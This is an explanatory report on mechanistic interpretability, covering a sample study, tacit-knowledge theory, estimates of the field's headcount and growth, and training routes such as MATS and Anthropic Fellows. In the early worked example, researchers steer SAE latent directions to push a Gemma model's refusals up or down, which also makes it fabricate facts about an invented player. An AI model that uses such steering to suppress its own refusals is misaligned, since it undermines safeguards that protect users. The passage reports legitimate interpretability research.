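# Tacit knowledge and workforce growth in mechanistic interpretability

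## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what would make knowledge of it tacit?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internals of neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. The field grew from a handful of people around 2020 to hundreds by 2025, and many of them hope it will help show whether powerful AI systems are safe. Governments, companies and philanthropists may decide to pay for this research on a large scale only once the danger from AI is obvious. The question is whether money that arrives that late can buy researchers as good as those who trained for years. The answer depends on what experienced researchers know, how much of it a newcomer could learn from papers and code, and how long the rest takes to learn.

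Engineers train a neural network on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour by hand. After each example, they adjust the network's numbers, called weights or parameters, so that it does a little better next time. When the network processes a prompt, it computes further numbers, called activations, which are its intermediate results. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers can see all of these numbers and "just don't know what any of it means". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding out what they mean into three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

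Taking the network apart is hard because the obvious unit, the neuron (a single position in the list of activations), may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent ones. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

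### One project from start to finish

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), a study of how language models handle unfamiliar names, is a fairly representative example of mechanistic interpretability. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues carried it out within MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. When asked about a basketball player who does not exist, a chat model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes invents a birthplace. The researchers wanted to find out whether anything inside the model indicates that the name is unfamiliar. They took players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and they discarded the rest.

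Next they recorded the activations at the end of each name and passed them through sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list, in which only a few entries, called latents, are active at a time. Its training minimises

loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

where x is the original activations, SAE(x) is the attempt to rebuild them, a(x) is the long list, and ‖a(x)‖₀ counts its active entries. The number λ sets the price of each one. The hope is that a latent which has to earn its place will have a readable meaning. For every latent, Ferrando and Obeso's team took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names. A score near 1 marks a latent that fires almost only on known names; the reverse subtraction finds the latents for unknown ones. They kept the latents whose worst score across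 the four kinds of name was highest, so that a mere detector of famous basketball players could not win.

So far the researchers had found only a correlation. To test their hypothesis that the chat version of the model relies on these signals when it declines to answer, they added a multiple of a latent's direction d to the activations (x becomes x + αd) while the model processed 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction raised the smaller Gemma model's refusal rate to almost 100%. Adding the "known" direction lowered it slightly and led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, an invented player it had otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers edited the weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

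Finally, they tried to rule out simpler explanations. Changing a model's activations enough in any direction might disrupt its output, so they ran the same test with ten random latents for comparison. They also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" latents were active more often on those. When they repeated the study on the larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found similar patterns but weaker effects.

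A circuit is a group of components that together perform a computation. In this study, some parts of the model gathered a name into its final position, and later parts carried facts about it to the end of the prompt. The team traced that circuit with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *PatchLens* with two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run pasted in. If the answer switches to Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference. If it stays Rome, the information lies elsewhere. A probe is a small statistical model, often a linear regression, that predicts one property from the activations,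 such as whether a prompt is harmful. Probes find correlations, so showing that the network uses what a probe has found requires an intervention.

Ferrando and colleagues published their code, so a competent stranger could rerun all of this, but it is much less clear whether that stranger could have designed it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension*, a book of the 1960s reissued in 2009, the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise a face they know among a million but usually cannot explain how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, shows that the slogan can mean either that people cannot tell at this moment or that nobody ever could. The difference matters to a funder, because on the first reading money could pay somebody to write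 the knowledge down. A working definition has to cover both readings, so tacit knowledge here means skill or judgment that a person can use but has not put into words, or cannot. Codified knowledge is what people have set down in papers, tutorials, code or checklists, so that a stranger can learn it without meeting its author.

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a new laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided such knowledge into three kinds according to why it remains unwritten.

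- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as he put it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. A physicist who has stopped pumping out the vacuum chamber fully for trial runs may never think to mention it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding the same bicycle through traffic takes some, and so does speaking a language.

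Collins thought that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge but not, for the foreseeable future, collective tacit knowledge. Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much to researchers who work at a keyboard, but collective knowledge might. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal requires someone who knows what other people will accept. A sense of what counts as a convincing explanation of a neural network could also be collective knowledge.

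All three kinds feel alike to the learner, and they mostly occur together. A newcomer who is stuck cannot tell whether the missing knowledge could be explained in one sentence or would take several years of immersion to acquire, and neither can their employer.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* also contains a harder objection, that Collins ends up classifying tasks instead of what people know. On his account, a robot that cycles by formula makes human cycling less tacit, although no human rider has learned anything. Collins had little patience with philosophical puzzles about whether tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, since someone who can ride a bike knows how to ride one. His view is adequate for most purposes, but the objection matters for staffing because a tool that performs a task may remove the need for a skill without teaching it to anyone.

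### Unwritten, slow and mentor-bound

A skill can be unwritten but quick to learn, or slow to learn but not mentor-bound. A skill is mentor-bound if people can acquire it only, or much faster, through contact with someone who has it. People who call a skill tacit often assume that it takes years to learn and that only a master can pass it on. Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) includes personal contact in its definition of tacit knowledge, which is what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot pass on, or have not passed on, in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

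Collins's sapphire case is the best evidence for distinguishing them. Physicists in Moscow had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire crystals, once struck, ring for an extraordinarily long time, and no Western laboratory had matched their measurements. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian experimenter then worked in Glasgow for a week. The measurement succeeded there during his second week-long visit, in the summer of 1999. The Glasgow physicists had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread, to halve the pumping time, and to grease the thread by running it behind an ear. They had also learned patience from the Russian, who would vary his set-up for days before he believed a result. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

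This knowledge was unwritten and hard to get without contact, yet the learners acquired it in about three weeks of shared work. However, they were already expert physicists who shared what Collins calls the language of science with their teacher, which a beginner would not. Contact made learning faster but was perhaps not necessary, since an Australian group briefly mentioned a replication of its own in July 1999.

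In other trades the three properties occur together. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi observed that a medical student can read the symptoms of every disease in a textbook but cannot use them before learning to apply them at the bedside. He held that students learn to diagnose a disease or identify a species only by practising under a teacher, and that a taxonomist becomes expert at classifying new insects only after many years. The properties can also occur separately. Cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, but many children learn to ride in a few afternoons. Linear algebra is in many textbooks but still takes months to learn. A trade secret might fit on a single page and be unavailable to anyone who does not know an insider.

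Skills can also move from one class to another, as activation patching partly has. Experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed that different choices of metric and method could lead to different results, so a researcher who knew only the definition could go wrong without noticing. Heimersheim and Nanda then published advice and pitfalls from their own experience in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), so newcomers can now read some of what they would once have had to learn from colleagues.

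A workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues gives some idea of what newcomers can and cannot learn from reading. Thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research worked through a tutorial on the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate states into words. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found hints of interesting behaviour on their own prompts, but they struggled to get from a single prompt to an experiment that could support a general claim. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that the barrier was experiment design, not the technique. One short workshop cannot show whether this gap arose because experiment design is unwritten, slow to learn, or simply missing from that tutorial.

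The difference matters because money affects the three properties differently. If a skill is unwritten but could be written down, doing so takes some of an expert's time. A skill that is slow to learn takes calendar time whatever the budget. A mentor-bound skill takes up the hours of people who already have it, and if there are few of them, a large grant will not quickly produce more.

### Equivalent at which level?

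"As good as those who trained over years" can describe three kinds of researcher. A project researcher can carry out a project under regular supervision. In the study of unfamiliar names, that would mean building the dataset, running the SAEs and steering the model while someone more experienced reviewed the results every week. An independent researcher, whoever the employer is, can choose, run and check a project without such supervision. This person has to think of the comparison with random latents unprompted and recognize when a project should be abandoned. An agenda-setter can open a line of research that others then work on. Chris Olah did this with image models, where he found neurons that detected curves. Nanda recalled that this work made it seem plausible to him that people could understand neural networks after all.

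Researchers' abilities are harder to compare at more senior levels. If two project researchers have the same question and supervisor, one can compare the soundness of their studies within months. Comparing independent researchers takes several projects, because their worth shows in the errors they catch without help. Agenda-setters can't be tested in advance, because the proof is that other people follow their lead. Their work relies on research taste, the judgment of which problem, experiment or anomaly to pursue. Polanyi argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for an inquiry. Late funding might therefore produce a great many project researchers and no agenda-setters. That would be a success if the field lacked people to carry out research, but close to useless if it lacked people who know what research to do.

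### Serial research time

Hiring more people cannot shorten serial research time, which is the calendar time that research or training needs because one step must follow another. Nate Soares, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gave a toy model of it in *a note about differential technological development*. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, and the work within a strand has to go in order, so this part takes 25 years even with more than four people. If the deadline is 26 years away and something brings it forward by two years, the effort fails, even if all 900 parallel person-years are complete.

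The numbers are invented, and Soares calls his real view more complex. He considers the search for the right theoretical concepts serial. He sees observing how existing systems behave as more parallel, along with having many people study what an artificial mind is thinking. Much of mechanistic interpretability seems to belong in the more parallel category, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to spend late. One reader replied that parts of interpretability look serial too, such as working out how to interpret transformers, the networks behind language models. The study of unfamiliar names supports both views. Hundreds of people could run similar studies of other behaviours at the same time, but none could have started before somebody had worked out how to train SAEs.

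Better tools can shorten the sequence or let more people work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. With an accurate enough simulator of the production line, they could run many of the tests in parallel. Ferrando and colleagues similarly used ready-made SAEs, so they did not have to train their own before they could begin.

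Research training takes place in sequence, because what a newcomer learns from a second project depends partly on what went wrong in the first. Ten newcomers who have each completed one project therefore don't have the same expertise as one person who has completed ten. Suppose, for illustration, that becoming an independent researcher takes two years of successive projects. Funding complete beginners eighteen months before the field needs them would then produce no independent researchers in time, even if the funding were doubled. It could still produce project researchers if enough experienced people were free to supervise them.

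## How many people work in the field, and how fast did the number grow?

Rob Wiblin gave the usual account of the field's growth in July 2025, when he introduced Neel Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the field had grown from "probably a handful" of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds", but gave no source for either number. In the second part of the interview, he dropped the word "potentially". Nanda did not correct him, and said only that the field was tiny when he joined it about four years earlier.

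A total in the hundreds is plausible, since Nanda alone had mentored about 50 people in that time, but it includes both students who spent one summer on a project and heads of laboratory teams. A funder would rather know the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people working half time count as one. *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team, came closer to this with an estimate of "perhaps 50 full time positions", 17 of them on the team itself. The team did not explain how it arrived at 50, though it was hiring from this small pool and probably knew most of the people in it.

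### Counting organisations

Stephen McAleese published a much more detailed count in September 2025, covering technical AI safety as a whole. He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He listed 70 technical organisations, and those still active had 620 FTEs in total. An exponential curve best fitted the FTE numbers from 2010 to 2025, with growth of 21% a year.

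McAleese gave each organisation one label. The figures for the ten labelled "interpretability" add up to 122 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, the start-up Goodfire 29, the research organisation Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. The other six have eight or fewer each.

Because each organization has a single label, the interpretability count leaves out many people. All 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind are in a miscellaneous category, although Nanda's interpretability team works there. OpenAI's 15 are under language model safety, although OpenAI also has an interpretability team. The UK AI Security Institute's 50 are under evaluations, but some study model internals. Most academics and independent researchers are missing from the data altogether.

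The labels may also cover people who work outside the field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as one of 13 safety teams at Anthropic, so McAleese's count of 40 may include staff from the others. Arb Research also puts Transluce's work in a separate category from interpretability, for AI systems that explain other AI systems. Apart Research, a safety organisation, appears twice in McAleese's table, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, which inflates the 620 but not the 122.

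Readers made some of these objections in the comments. One, who works on technical safety at a university, argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and missed the many researchers who do safety work without calling it that. This reader expected the undercount to outweigh any overcount. McAleese agreed that his figure was a proxy and said that his method would entirely miss, for example, a language model researcher who divides the week between benchmarks and alignment. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence complained of an overcount in a companion list of non-technical organisations. McAleese had listed the centre at 25 FTEs, but the reader thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese offered to lower the number.

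Another reader thought the curve was flattening and looked more like an S than an exponential. McAleese replied that it was only September, so some of the organisations founded in 2025 were not in the data yet.

A bigger problem is that McAleese seems to have drawn the curve from a table that gives each organisation's founding year but only one staff figure. If so, the curve includes 40 people at Anthropic from 2021 onwards, although its interpretability team had only 17 in April 2024, after hiring ten people in 2023. A curve drawn this way includes new organisations but misses growth inside old ones, so it overstates the early headcount and understates the growth rate. Applying the same procedure to the interpretability rows alone gives 40 people in 2021 and 122 in 2025, or growth of 32% a year, which is almost certainly too low.

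### Counting by research topic

Arb Research estimated how many FTEs work on each line of research. Its review has 14 entries under interpretability. The low ends of their ranges add up to 384 and the high ends to 934, but neither sum is a reliable headcount because the entries overlap. For example, Ferrando and Obeso are listed among the people working on extracting latent knowledge, but their study of unfamiliar names, which used SAEs, appears under sparse coding. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have the same range, 30 to 60, and the same ten names. Those names include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who are both unlikely to be full-time interpretability researchers.

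The two entries closest to the core of the field are more useful. Arb Research estimated 100 to 200 FTEs in reverse engineering and 50 to 100 in sparse coding, which is mostly work on SAEs. The total is 100 to 200 if everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, and 150 to 300 if the groups don't overlap. McAleese's count of 122 falls within the first range but below the second. Adding the people it misses at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities would raise it, perhaps enough to fit both.

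These are quick estimates. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and said they were specialists in almost none of the topics. In the comments on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a reader from the company AE Studio reported that the entry on its work contained invented titles. That entry was not about interpretability, but the report is a reason not to rely on any single row. Still, two rough methods suggest that the field had between 100 and 300 FTEs in 2025, and 200 is a sensible working figure for its core.

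### Was it really a handful in 2020?

The starting number depends on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguished four uses of the word.

- In the narrow technical sense, the research must find causal mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output. The steering experiments in the study of unfamiliar names would qualify. The earlier step, which only found latents that correlated with known names, would not.
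- In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals qualifies.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the work has to come from a particular community, which formed around Chris Olah's research and the AI safety movement.
- In the broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, one that requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. This definition would exclude most of the field's early work.

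The figure of "a handful in 2020" is true only of mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense. Olah introduced the term that year for work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that highlight which pixels influenced a classification. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had already been examining the internals of language models for several years. They published focused studies from 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave interpretability a track at its main conference in 2020. Olah's colleagues turned from images to language in 2021, when others were already working on it. Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe noted that two other groups had used it in 2020.

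The older community is still active, and the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* came out in 2025, but many of its members started calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe incentives for doing so, including students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to give grants to. Some of the growth since 2020 is therefore relabelling. An NLP researcher with eight years' experience who adopts the new name adds one to the headcount without increasing the world's supply of skill.

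### The growth rate

If a field grows from N₀ people to N₁ over t years, the average annual growth rate is

g = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/t) − 1

If the field grew from 10 people to 200 in five years, it grew by about 82% a year, since the fifth root of 20 is about 1.82. If it started with 5 people, the rate was about 109% a year. The starting and ending numbers are assumptions, and changing them changes the growth rate considerably.

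| People in 2020 | People in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 109% |
| 10 | 200 | 82% |
| 10 | 122 | 65% |
| 20 | 200 | 58% |
| 100 | 500 | 38% |

Only the 122 comes from a count. The last row is a guess at the totals with the older NLP community included from the beginning. Under that broader definition, the field would be larger but would have grown much more slowly.

Growth from Anthropic's 50 positions in April 2024 to McAleese's 122 FTEs in September 2025 would mean an increase of almost 90% a year. This calculation doesn't rely on a guess about 2020, but the two estimates were made with different methods, and McAleese may have included jobs that Anthropic's team left out. "Roughly doubling each year" is a fair description of the narrow community's growth, as long as readers don't take it as a measurement.

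Workshop attendance is one measure that does not depend on anyone's list of organisations. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third meeting in 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno reported that the second drew over 600 people at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. That is strong evidence of interest but weaker evidence of the size of the workforce, because people already at a large conference can walk into any workshop that sounds interesting.

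Submissions are an imperfect measure because not all of them are new work. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* also invited papers that another conference had already accepted or was still reviewing. Machine learning as a whole is expanding too. ICML (2026), the conference that hosted the third workshop, received 247 proposals for workshops of all kinds, up about 65% from roughly 150 the year before. A similar rise in interpretability papers would therefore be little evidence of growth specific to interpretability.

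Paper counts can also overstate the field's growth. Until mid-2023 the newer community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers, so a yearly count starting in 2020 would jump when these researchers began submitting to conferences, even if their number hadn't changed. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a web version of Arb Research's data, lists 202 papers for 2025, including 44 on sparse coding and 33 on reverse engineering. Some papers appear under two headings, and one year's count can't show growth. Nobody seems to have published a count of papers or authors that uses the same method for every year.

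Because of the same gap, figures for late 2026 have to be extrapolated. If the organisations in McAleese's count of 122 FTEs grew by 21% a year, the rate he found for AI safety in general, they would have about 155 FTEs by December 2026, or about 290 if they kept doubling every year. At the same two rates, the working figure of 200 for the core of the field would grow to roughly 250 or 475.

### Why experience lags behind headcount

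Suppose a field starts with six people in 2020, doubles every year, and nobody leaves. It has 12 people in 2021, then 24, 48, 96, and 192 in 2025. Half of the 192 arrived within the past year, and another 48 arrived the year before. Only 24 have been there for three years or more, and they were the whole field in 2022.

At any growth rate, the number of people with at least three years in a field is the headcount of three years ago minus those who have since left. If nobody leaves, the share with less than a year is g / (1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate. That is 50% for a field that doubles every year and about 17% for one that grows by 21%. Average time in the field settles at about 1.4 years with annual doubling and just over five years at 21% growth. If a fifth of the people leave each year and the field still doubles, the share of newcomers rises from 50% to 60%.

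Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024. If none of the ten people hired in 2023 had left by then, at least ten of the 17 had been there for less than a year and a half. Nanda was 26 and had about four years in the field when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, and he was already one of the field's senior figures. He attributed this largely to timing, because people in a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

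Time in the field is only a rough guide to skill, and the model counts every newcomer as a beginner. A relabelled NLP researcher is not a beginner, and a physicist who changes fields already knows how to run a research project. But Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many in the newer community came from outside machine learning. Experience is probably most diluted in the narrow community, which also has the highest growth figures.

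A sudden increase in funding would further reduce the share of experienced people. If the imaginary field of 192 people tripled in 2026 instead of doubling, it would have 576 people, but only the 48 who were there in 2023 would have three years' experience. That is one in twelve, compared with one in eight under steady doubling. The first of the extra recruits would not reach three years until 2029.

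## Through which labs, universities and training programmes did people enter?

### Jobs at the labs

The narrow community began as a small team around Chris Olah, so the first way in was to get a job with him. Amodei recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI. At OpenAI, his team studied image models and in 2020 began publishing the results in a series of articles called Circuits. The work was extremely detailed. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) said that he and his colleagues wrote two papers on curve detectors alone and understood the circuit well enough to rewrite it from scratch. Interpretability was not an obvious career move, and Olah also remembered a longtime colleague telling him matter-of-factly that all research in the field was "bullshit".

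When Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the company and turned to language models. In 2021 the new team worked out some of the basic mathematics and built the software it needed. Newcomers who joined then received a salary and worked near the people who were inventing the methods.

Neel Nanda, one of the early recruits, has only an undergraduate degree. According to AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he graduated from Cambridge and did several research internships before working with Olah at Anthropic. He then did independent research and wrote materials for newcomers before joining the language model interpretability team at DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had expected to be an individual researcher there. The team's lead stepped down a few months after he arrived, and Nanda gradually took over.

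Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, but none of the three labs seems to have published a team size for 2026. *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an Anthropic job advertisement, describes the team as "fast-growing". The job requires at least two to five years of managing technical teams and a background in machine learning or a related field, but familiarity with mechanistic interpretability is only a bonus. The manager would work alongside a research lead, who presumably does need that familiarity. If this division of labour works, a lab with plenty of money can hire experienced managers from the rest of the software industry, and only the research leads have to come from within the field.

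New recruits would also find different work than in 2021. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on trying to understand networks fully over the long term. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding why a model misbehaved. Nanda described a similar change at Google DeepMind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

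### University groups

Some academics were doing related work before Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". In 2017, David Bau was matching individual units in image networks to visual concepts. Mor Geva, who now runs a group at Tel Aviv University, spent part of her doctorate studying how the layers of a transformer act as memories.

The author list of the survey by Sharkey and colleagues gives some idea of where academics worked in January 2025. Bau and Eric Todd were at Northeastern University; Max Tegmark, Eric Michaud and Stephen Casper were at MIT; and Martin Wattenberg was at Harvard. Nandi Schoots had posts at two London colleges. There seem to be no figures for the size of these groups, apart from McAleese's estimate for Bau's, or for how many students each takes in a year.

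A doctoral student gets an adviser and several years to work on one subject. Amodei thought interpretability suited universities because it resembles basic science and much of it does not need enormous computing resources. Nanda was less enthusiastic about doctorates. When 80,000 Hours asked how he had achieved so much so early, he joked that skipping a doctorate had helped most, because it saved him from "wasting five years of my life".

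A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2020 would have finished in 2025, so universities are only now producing graduates who joined when the narrow community was a handful of people. New doctoral places funded in 2026 would produce their first graduates in about 2031. Those students would contribute before then, since doctoral students do much of the research in their groups.

### MATS

MATS began supporting researchers in late 2021. It describes summer 2022 as its first full-scale cohort, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. It had 98 fellows in summer 2025 and announced 120 for summer 2026, its largest cohort so far.

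| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of fellows roughly quadrupled in four years, while the number of mentors grew fourteenfold. MATS therefore expanded by recruiting mentors, and each mentor now has fewer fellows on average than in 2022. The last column exaggerates the change somewhat, because several mentors may now share one fellow. Cohorts have also become more frequent. One finished on 4 December 2026, the next starts on 19 January 2027, and another follows in June.

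MATS fellows work full time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a member of MATS staff who helps them plan and get unstuck. For summer 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. Fellows who do well can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply.

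MATS has become much harder to get into. In winter 2023–24 it had 429 applicants and accepted 15% of them. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, gives figures of about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of 5–6%. The number of offers matches MATS's own figure for fellows, but MATS does not seem to have published the number of applicants.

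For that cohort, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against a rubric, and about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a companion analysis, gives the formula for applicants in empirical research, the category that includes most interpretability:

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

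R stands for research skills, T for technical execution (half machine learning engineering, the rest software engineering and mathematics) and S for soft skills. Before adding the scores, MATS multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist with perfect marks but distant experience would get 0.30 instead of 0.50 for research, which would lower their total by a fifth. The formula therefore favours people already close to the field, although MATS says it welcomes people of all backgrounds and the physicist might still get in.

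It is doubtful how well anyone can identify good researchers this way. In three cohorts, a commercial coding test predicted admission to MATS fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time. But among the people admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. Everything in the application combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

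This is partly a statistical effect. Mentors rate only the people they admit, most of whom code well, so coding skill can explain little of the difference between them. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. Even so, a funder who had to choose a thousand trainees from written applications should expect many mistakes.

### How much of MATS is interpretability?

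In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects at MATS involved mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability of some kind, which MATS decided was too much. It now has seven tracks, including biosecurity and policy, but none for interpretability. Mentors such as Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both of Google DeepMind, offer it within the empirical track.

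If a fifth to a half of the 120 fellows in summer 2026 worked on interpretability, that would be 24 to about 60 people. The lower end seems more likely. Even 24 in one summer would be a large intake for a field whose core had perhaps 200 FTEs the year before.

Nanda alone accounts for a good part of the total. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 fellows. When strangers email him to ask for mentorship, he tells them to apply to MATS. In his own selection process for winter 2023–24, applicants took a month-long remote course and then did a short research sprint, and he used the results to decide whom to take on for the main programme. This works more like a trial period and tests the skill he is looking for more directly than an application form would, but it takes more of everyone's time.

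Some of his fellows' work falls outside mechanistic interpretability as defined here. His project descriptions now include "simpler black box methods", such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, when these suit the problem better than studying the model's internals.

MATS has also had more offers of mentorship than it could use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only about 80. For summer 2025, it accepted 57 of 115 mentor applicants. In the winter round, it accepted a smaller share of applicants from interpretability than from some other areas, in keeping with its plan to make the programme less dominated by interpretability. Some people willing to train newcomers to the field were therefore not given any fellows, though it is unclear how good they would have been as mentors.

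### The Anthropic Fellows programme and similar schemes

Anthropic announced a six-month pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people, to start in March 2025, mainly to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety. By autumn 2026, it had taken more than 200 fellows and shortened the fellowship to four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose one and develop it with a mentor. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic full time, so the programme is partly a way to recruit staff as well as train them.

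Applicants need neither a doctorate nor machine learning experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026). The school's careers page lists five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027, none specifically for interpretability. Anthropic names mechanistic interpretability as one of six research areas within its safety work, but does not seem to have said how many of the 200 chose it. Some certainly did, since one group of fellows released open-source software for tracing circuits. Shone was also a fellow while working on *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which found that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier research had suggested.

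The fellowship pays better than MATS. The University of Chicago lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $127,000 per person over four months. MATS spends $43,200 on stipend and computing over a shorter period, and also provides housing and food. Neither sum includes the mentor's time, which is probably the most valuable thing a fellow receives.

Other programmes are smaller or less well documented. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran its Astra Fellowship at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for another programme, so two programmes do not necessarily provide twice as much supervision as one. ARENA, which trains engineers for AI safety research, offers coding tutorials that people can also work through alone. Nanda advises them to write the code themselves and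 use a language model only as a tutor, because otherwise they will not understand the code. The tutorials may well prepare people for a fellowship, but they cannot provide experience of choosing an unanswered research question.

### Start-ups and non-profits

From 2023 onwards, people who had entered through the labs, universities and MATS started their own organisations. MATS counts more than 30 initiatives that its alumni co-founded, including Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs, though most of the initiatives do not specialise in interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo and took part in MATS, said in a testimonial for the programme that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside networks during training.

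Such organisations can in turn employ people from the same programme. The alumni work that MATS features includes a paper by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda on how small networks learn mathematical operations. By January 2025 Chughtai worked at Apollo, as did at least five of his co-authors on the survey of open problems. Jessica Rumbelow, another featured alumna, was at Leap Labs by then and had returned to MATS as a mentor.

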